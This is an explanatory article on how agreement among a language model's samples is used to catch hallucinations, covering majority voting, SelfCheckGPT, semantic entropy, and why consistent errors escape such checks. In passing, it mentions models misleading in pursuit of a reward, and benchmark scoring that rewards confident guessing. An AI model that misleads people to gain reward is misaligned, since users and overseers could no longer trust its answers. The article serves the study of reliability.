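# When a language model agrees with itself and is wrong: the limits of self-consistency, and checking answers against outside sources

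## How agreement between samples is used to judge an answer

Self-consistency is the agreement among several answers that one language model gives to the same question. A large language model produces text by predicting how a passage continues, and its false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its true ones. A user without a reference work can still ask the question ten times and compare the answers. Since 2022, researchers have used this comparison to pick one answer from a batch and to estimate whether an answer is true. These methods need no database or extra training, but they rely on an assumption about model errors that holds for only some of them.

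### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample.

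Each token depends on the ones before it, so two samples that differ at the third word can follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers. Samples differ more often when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned Messi will put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the one sampled is arbitrary.

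The user can change the spread through a setting called temperature, written T. The software divides every score by T before it applies softmax. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent form that needs only the probabilities: raise each one to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they sum to 1. For three candidate words with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the results are:

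| Candidate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Word B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Word C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probability distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in principle the answer is the same every time. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing, because a long answer gives many chances to draw a bad one.

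A higher temperature makes samples more varied but can also lead to more mistakes. Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested three small models on 240 arithmetic and variable-tracking problems. The accuracy of the model without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, fell from 5.8% under greedy decoding to 3.8% at a temperature of 1. The accuracy of the two tuned models held steady, at about 30% for Mixtral-8x7B. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes the choice of temperature as a trade-off between reliability and diversity, and reports that using one fixed temperature for all samples is still standard practice.

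### Voting over reasoning paths

The name self-consistency comes from a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) presented in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to get better answers to reasoning problems. The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Earlier work used greedy decoding, which gave a single chain of steps. Wang and colleagues instead sampled up to 40 chains per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. They then compared only the final answers and chose the most common one.

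In one of their problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain from Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and got 40. Two sampled chains got the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The researchers hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty chains tend to reach different answers.

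Voting produced large gains for the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% correct with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. A much smaller model, UL2, went only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong chains. In a separate test on a version of GPT-3, taking the single most probable sample helped much less than voting. Agreement between samples was therefore a better guide to the right answer than the probability of an individual chain.

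In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also used agreement to judge the chosen answer. They found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was positively correlated with accuracy, and proposed treating a low share as a sign that the model is uncertain. This correlation across many questions doesn't establish what a high share means for any one question. A vote adds information only to the extent that the samples don't all make the same mistake.

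Agreement between samples on a conclusion is weak evidence that the statements leading to it are true. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM correctly answered no in one sampled chain of reasoning, but it supported that answer with two population figures that were both slightly wrong.

### Support for each sentence of a longer text

Voting needs short answers that a program can match exactly. A biography of several paragraphs has no single final answer, and some of its sentences may be true while others are false. Manakul and colleagues therefore scored each sentence separately:

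1. Generate the text to be checked at temperature 0.
2. Draw 20 more texts from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the original and each of the 20 samples, ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no.
4. Count a yes as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the samples.

If 18 of the 20 samples support a sentence and two do not, it scores 0.10. If only three support it, it scores 0.85, and the method flags it as a likely invention. The paper also tests four other ways to compare sentences with samples, including word overlap and a model trained to recognise contradictions. The yes-or-no question worked best, but it was among the more computationally demanding methods because it takes a model call for every pair of sentence and sample.

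To build a test set, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found 27% of the sentences accurate. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector flags many false sentences with few false alarms. Random guessing would score the same as the percentage of false sentences, here 72.96 out of 100, so the scores look higher than they would on a more accurate text. The method scored 93.42, against 87.51 for the best detector that used GPT-3's token probabilities.

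They also tested an outside source by replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score for spotting false sentences hardly changed, at 93.59. The correlation with human judgement when ranking whole passages by accuracy rose from 78 to 86, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The single paragraph therefore did at least as well as the 20 samples, but using it requires having the right paragraph in the first place.

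### Counting meanings with semantic entropy

Both methods depend on what counts as agreement. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but a program that compares strings will count them as three different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed the idea further.

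The method groups answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "She was born in Paris in 1950" entails "She was born in Paris", but the second does not entail the first, so they differ in meaning. The method treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because the word "Paris" asserts nothing unless it answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

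The program compares each sample in turn with one member of every existing group. If each entails the other, the sample joins that group; if no group fits, it starts a new one. The resulting groups are semantic clusters. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained on entailment and checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases, where it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the same task.

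Semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples spread over the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and p(c) is the probability that a sample falls into cluster c. It can be computed from the model's probabilities. When these are unavailable, as with many commercial models, the share of samples in each cluster can be used instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs about as well.

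Suppose ten samples fall into three clusters of seven, two and one. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because it is computed with natural logarithms. If all ten samples mean the same thing, they form one cluster with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

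The entropy depends on the temperature as well as the model. If the three words in the table above were complete answers, the same model on the same question would have an entropy of 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 1.02 at 2. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, which kept the answers reasonably accurate with some variety. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and reported that the details of sampling mattered little. Scores from different settings still can't be compared directly.

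Clustering can also fail. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sampled answer was "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The entailment test put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so the method flagged a correct answer as doubtful. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the passage into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy over fresh answers to those questions.

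### Measuring how well a detector works

Studies of semantic entropy mostly report results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In an example with five questions, a model answers three correctly, with semantic entropies of 0, 0 and 0.33, and two wrongly, with entropies of 0.80 and 0. The AUROC is the fraction of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with ties counting as half. The wrong answer at 0.80 has higher entropy than all three right answers, which adds 3 points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two right answers and is lower than the third, which adds 1. The AUROC is therefore 4/6,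 or 0.67. It falls short of 1 only because of the wrong answer at 0, on which every sample agreed.

The founding results come from models that are now several generations old. Kuhn and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answered without looking anything up, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it had a passage to read. On the trivia questions, ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 clusters when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

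An AUROC of 0.79 means that about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer is ranked in the wrong order. The effect in practice depends on how much disagreement the user accepts before withholding an answer. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of withholding the answer whenever the samples disagreed. On TriviaQA, the rule cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% of questions to 11.3%, while correct answers fell from 77.0% to 74.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1%, but correct answers fell much further than Gemma's, from 79.9% to 58.4%.

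Results on very small models have been weaker. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 600 responses and found an AUROC of only 0.638 for agreement between samples. Semantic entropy gave correct responses more suspicious scores than incorrect ones. The study is small, but it suggests that the method needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

### The assumption behind the methods

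All three methods assume that a model will give the same answer consistently when it has the knowledge to answer, and a different answer each time when it is making one up. Manakul and colleagues state this as their motivating idea, and Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that faulty chains of reasoning lead to different answers. The assumption has since appeared in practical advice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains semantic entropy to medical readers by saying that agreement makes an answer more trustworthy, and calls the method ready for use as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

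Using agreement between samples as evidence that an answer is true rests on the assumption that a model's answers stay the same when it has learned the fact correctly and vary when it makes them up. This assumption supports the inference only if every answer falls into one of those two groups. A falsehood learned in training falls into neither, and the assumption gives no reason to expect it to vary between samples.

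Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude consistent errors learned from common misconceptions in the training data, cases in which a model misleads in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method, semantic entropy, does not guarantee factuality. But they argue that confabulations were a principal kind of error in the models they tested, because semantic entropy beat a detector that could in theory catch the other kinds too. This evidence comes from 2023 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the mix of errors can change.

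Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and defined the two kinds of error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They found that inconsistent errors become rarer as models grow, but self-consistent errors do not.

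Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that makes an inconsistent error when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. If ten samples split evenly between the two, the semantic entropy is 0.69, which gives a detector a signal it can use.

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a self-consistent error. Asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong answer, even though pi is about 3.14. The paper also reports the opposite failure. On a question about US senators, the answer at temperature 0 was right but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong, so a consistency check would have cast doubt on a true statement, and a user would have spent some time verifying it needlessly. The same check would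 miss the pi error when every sample repeats it, because the semantic entropy is then 0, the same score as for ten samples that all name Paris as the capital of France.

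## What more samples can and cannot tell you

Drawing more samples shows more precisely how often a model gives each answer to a prompt. It doesn't check those answers against anything outside the model, because every sample comes from the same trained model and the same prompt. If a model answers a question about pi wrongly 95% of the time, a thousand samples will estimate that rate closely but won't lower it. How often an answer appears is evidence that it's true only to the extent that the model's common answers tend to be right, which varies from question to question.

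### A vote settles on the model's most likely answer

For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, samples are independent, so nothing in one affects the next. Every possible answer has a fixed probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it. As the number of samples grows, the share that give each answer approaches that probability, so the winner of a vote becomes the model's most probable answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, on any one question, a vote with unlimited samples is always right if the correct answer is the most probable one, and never right otherwise.

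Whether the correct answer comes out on top depends partly on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time. It might give one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and four others 5% each, or it might give thirteen wrong answers 5% each. One sample is equally likely to be right either way, but votes turn out very differently. With ties broken at random, the chance that the vote returns the right answer is approximately:

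| Samples in the vote | One wrong answer at 45% | Thirteen wrong answers at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 36% | 78% |
| 40 | 24% | over 99% |
| 100 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

When the errors are scattered, the vote is almost always right even though 65% of the samples are wrong. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an answer found in only 20% of samples wins because the other 80% all differ. When one wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding samples makes the vote less accurate, and a user who sees only the samples can't tell that the leading answer is false.

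The speed at which a vote settles depends on the gap between the two most probable answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved that the chance of any other result falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives an explicit bound. If there are A possible answers and the gap is γ, a vote over n samples returns the most probable answer with a probability of at least

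1 − (A − 1)e^(−nγ²/2)

The bound allows for each of the A − 1 rivals catching up with the leader by chance. The gap is 0.10 in the case with one popular error and 0.30 in the case with thirteen scattered ones. The formula requires about 1,240 samples for the smaller gap and 160 for the larger to guarantee the leader a 99% chance of winning. These numbers are conservative, since the table shows that 40 samples are enough when the errors are scattered. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rougher estimate of 4/γ² samples to identify the leader with 95% confidence, or 400 and 44 for the two gaps.

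### Where voting stops helping on benchmarks

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, used at least 80 samples per question to estimate how accurate 11 reasoning models would be with an unlimited vote. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A single sample from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was right 64.2% of the time, and the unlimited vote reached 72.2%. On the other 27.8%, or about 55 questions, the model's most common answer was wrong, so more votes would not help. The gain was larger on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 74.4% to 90.0%.

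Many of the questions that a vote gets wrong are ones the model sometimes answers correctly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared voting accuracy with coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is right. They analysed 256 samples per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 competition mathematics problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. For the 43% of problems that make up the difference, the right answer was among the samples but was not the most common one, so a user would need some other way to recognise it.

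The same data contain many real examples of scattered errors. More than half the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, so most samples were wrong on more than half of the problems that voting got right. Voting can therefore be very useful for choosing an answer, even from a weak model.

Average accuracy can also rise even when voting hurts on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but on 56.6% of the questions the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. Gains of up to 66 percentage points on other questions outweighed these losses.

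High agreement was a poor guide to correctness in that experiment. On questions where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. The figure for Llama-3-8B was 28.6%, little better than picking one of the four options at random. Both models are small, and experts wrote the wrong options to be plausible, so these rates may not hold for stronger models or easier questions. Bahuguna did not find out why agreement was such a weak signal.

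### How independent samples become correlated votes

Samples are independent for one question but correlated when researchers pool results over many questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy for a model and half are hard. It gets the easy ones right 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time, so a sample is right 50% of the time overall. If one sample for a randomly chosen question is right, the question is probably easy, and the chance that a second sample for it is also right rises from 50% to 82%. The first sample doesn't influence the second, but both depend on how well the model handles that question.

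The error correlation, written ρ, measures this dependence. It is the variance of the success rate across questions, divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. In the example, the success rates lie 0.4 above and below the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the small Llama model on the same problems and found a correlation of about 0.0007 with the problem held fixed, and 0.40 when pooled over problems. The pooled correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 for two larger Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks.

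Survey statisticians have a standard way to express what such correlated observations are worth, because people from the same household also tend to give similar answers. Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The variance of the sum of n scores has n terms of size v, one for each sample, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair:

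variance of the sum = nv + n(n − 1)ρv = nv[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of m independent scores would have a variance of v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones. If ρ is 0, m equals n, and if ρ is 1, m is 1. For any ρ above 0, m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows. With the example's ρ of 0.64, ten samples per question carry as much information as 1.48 independent ones, and a thousand carry as much as 1.56.

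The formula applies exactly to estimates of average accuracy over many questions. It doesn't predict which answer will win a vote on a single question, because that depends on the probability of each answer. Ten samples are ten independent observations of what the model will answer to that prompt, but they count as far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence about whether the answer is true.

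### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic theorem on how many fallible votes can add up to a reliable verdict. Suppose jurors vote independently and the majority decides between two verdicts. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse than a single juror.

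Condorcet's conclusions that larger groups do better and that very large ones are nearly infallible are both controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later theorems with different premises, under which even a very large group can stay fallible. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to the independence assumption. Condorcet's model treats each vote as a separate response to the facts. Real jurors usually respond to one shared body of evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, more jurors can't correct it. Samples from one model are in a similar position because they share the trained model and the prompt. Different models have less in common, but they can also share errors.

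In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the actual accuracy of majority votes with the accuracy predicted by assuming that chains of reasoning are independent. They drew 32 chains per question on GSM8K and counted a vote as correct when more than half the chains were right. Single chains from Qwen2.5-7B were right about 79% of the time. If 32 chains with that accuracy were independent, their vote would be right on practically 100% of questions, but the actual vote was right on 81.9%. Single chains from Mistral-7B were right less than half the time. Assuming independence, its vote would be right on 20.6% of questions, but the actual vote was right on 42.4%.

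The calculation that treats samples as independent can overestimate or underestimate accuracy because it uses the same success rate for every question. When Yu and colleagues let the rate vary between questions, their predictions came within 1.5 percentage points of the observed accuracy for the three models they tested. The 32 chains had an effective sample size between 1.7 and 2.1.

### What ten ratings from one model are worth

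Many researchers now use language models to label text, and some ask for several ratings of each item in the hope of averaging out mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much the repetition helps. They had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether a candidate answer to a question agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times at a temperature of 0.7 under each of three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. The researchers compared the resulting 52,500 judgements with labels from human annotators.

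They computed the correlation separately for correct and incorrect candidates, so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The results for three of the models under the benchmark's standard prompt show how little further ratings would add:

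| Model | Correlation | Worth of 10 ratings | Worth of 20 ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

The last two columns are projections from the formula, because the researchers collected only ten ratings per item. Across all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part, the ceiling ranged from 1.04 to 3.13. The correlation was not clearly related to model size.

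Treating the ratings as independent makes results look more certain than they are. At the median correlation across the 42 combinations, the standard error is about 2.7 times too small. Zhang and Martinez also fitted a standard statistical model that assumes independence and estimates error rates without human labels. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations because the frequent runs of ten identical ratings raised its estimate of accuracy.

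The researchers then simulated raters whose individual ratings were right about 86% of the time. With no correlation, a majority of ten ratings classified 99.6% of items correctly. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure was 88.5%, and at 0.9 it was 86.5%, the same as for a single rating.

### An example with 1,000 answers

The same limit applies when a user looks for disagreement to find errors. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The user draws ten samples for each question and calls an answer unanimous if all ten mean the same thing. The counts in this invented example are:

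| | Unanimous | Samples disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A user who flags every answer on which the samples disagree will catch 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%, but will also flag 80 right answers. A user who trusts the 800 unanimous answers will be misled by 80 of them, or 10%. This is better than the 20% error rate over all 1,000 answers, but it may be far too high for a medical or legal question.

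Now suppose that a newer model makes only 20 inconsistent errors instead of 120, while the 80 self-consistent errors remain. This is an exaggerated version of the trend that Tan and colleagues reported as models grow. The newer model is better, with 900 right answers instead of 800. But disagreement now reveals only 20 of its 100 errors, so the detector catches 20% of them instead of 60%. If 90% of right answers are still unanimous, the other results change as follows:

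| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Share of errors that the rule catches | 60% | 20% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 60% | 18% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 10% | 9% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The model's overall error rate has halved, but the error rate among unanimous answers has barely changed. Most of the improvement came on questions where the samples had already disagreed. The detection rule is the same, but its AUROC of 0.55 is close to guessing. A detector's score on one model is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be on the next, and users deciding which answers to check need counts from the model they are using.

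Ten samples are also too few to show that a model always gives the same answer. If the chance of a different answer is d, the probability that all ten samples agree is (1 − d)^10, which falls to 5% when d is about 0.26. Ten agreeing samples therefore show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a different answer is below about 26%. A hundred agreeing samples lower this limit to about 3%, and 300 to 1%.

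Some of the 80 unanimous errors in the example might not be unanimous in a larger batch. A wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time has a 35% chance of appearing in all ten samples, but almost no chance of appearing in all of a hundred. A right answer given 90% of the time would fail to be unanimous just as often, so a user who took more samples and flagged any disagreement would catch more errors but also get more false alarms.

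## Why samples from one model come out alike

Ten samples can agree because the sampling software draws only the most likely tokens, or because the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. A user can loosen the sampling settings, but no reasonable setting adds much variety when the model strongly favors one answer. Developers train most chat models in ways that concentrate probability on fewer answers, so agreement between samples often reflects the training more than the accuracy of the answer.

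### Narrow settings and narrow distributions

Besides temperature, two common settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the model spreads its probability over many sensible words, raising k or p gives more varied samples.

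Loosening them helps much less when one token has almost all the probability. In an invented example, a wrong answer has a probability of 99% and the right answer 0.1%. The other 90,000 tokens in the vocabulary, nearly all of them nonsense at this point in the text, share the remaining 0.9% equally. Raising the temperature changes the probabilities as follows:

| | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
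|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 99.0% | 88.0% | 33.8% | 3.4% |
| Right answer | 0.10% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.11% |
| All other tokens | 0.9% | 11.7% | 65.9% | 96.5% |

The right answer's probability stays below 0.4% because most of the probability that the wrong answer loses goes to nonsense. Setting p to 0.9 removes the nonsense, but at a temperature of 1 it also removes the right answer, because the wrong answer alone has more than 90% of the probability. Every sample then gives the wrong answer.

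*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems across 14 language models. In Qwen3.5-35B, for example, a few tokens had most of the probability, and the many less likely tokens were a mix of sensible and senseless continuations. Larger models ranked sensible tokens slightly better, but the problem remained. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Recent models therefore still show the effect, although these tasks have many acceptable answers and most factual questions have only one.

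### What the training text and the scoring contribute

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model's probabilities roughly follow how often different continuations occur in that text. If a misconception appears more often than its correction, the base model is likely to favour it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors copied from the training text as one cause of false statements, and adds that later training removes some of these errors, including some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

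Errors about rare facts vary more from sample to sample. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. When they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. They attribute this error to a weakness of the model, which receives the word as multi-letter tokens rather than single letters.

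Tests also encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose penalties for wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right.

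A model that guesses can give a different answer each time, as the three birthdays show. But scoring answers only as right or wrong also rewards a model for always making the same guess. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 40% chance of being right and two others 30% each. A model that always gives the first answer will be right 40% of the time, while one that draws answers in proportion to their chances will be right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Training that rewards correct answers can therefore make a model repeat its best guess even when the evidence for it is weak.

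### Tuning on human preferences

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in at least two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In preference tuning, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

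Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people's taste for familiar text narrows the distribution at this step. They call this taste typicality bias, and model the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and compared the answers' helpfulness ratings with their probabilities under two base models. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

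Preference tuning maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Substituting the formula for r gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels out. This leaves the base probability raised to the power γ, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. Any temperature the user chooses then applies to a distribution that training has already sharpened.

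This argument fits creative writing best, because many poems or jokes can be equally good. A factual question has one right answer, and raters who recognise it should reward it. If they can't tell a true answer from a false one, they would tend to favour the more familiar one. That would help explain why models repeat misconceptions, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Poems from Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate versions, became less varied during training. A diversity score, which is higher when samples are less similar in meaning, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

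Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke is most likely to give a stereotypical one, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. The method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in creative writing, and kept Tulu-3's diversity score at around 30% after DPO. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage over asking for a list of all answers. With up to 100 answers per question, Verbalized Sampling covered slightly more of the valid answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (93.8% against 92.4%) and fewer with GPT-4o (87.2% against 92.8%).

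When a model is prompted for a list of different answers, the list can't replace independent samples in a consistency check. The model was told to vary its answers, so a varied list doesn't show that its answers to the original question would vary.

Chat formatting can also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

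### How often all ten samples fall into one cluster

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how this narrowing affects consistency checks. The main experiment used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and a limit of 40 tokens per answer. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all the samples fall into one semantic cluster.

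Liu's main method compares wording. It links two answers if they share at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters, and puts linked answers in the same cluster. The single-cluster rate was 40% with this method and 79% with a second method that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

Higher temperatures reduced the rate but left it substantial. In a smaller test with five samples on each of 50 questions, the rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1 and 38% at 1.5. On 200 questions, restricting Qwen3-14B to top-p sampling at 0.9 raised the rate from 28.5% to 33.5%.

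Liu used the same 200 questions to compare models at different stages of training, again clustering by wording:

| Model | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fully tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | Then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
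| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
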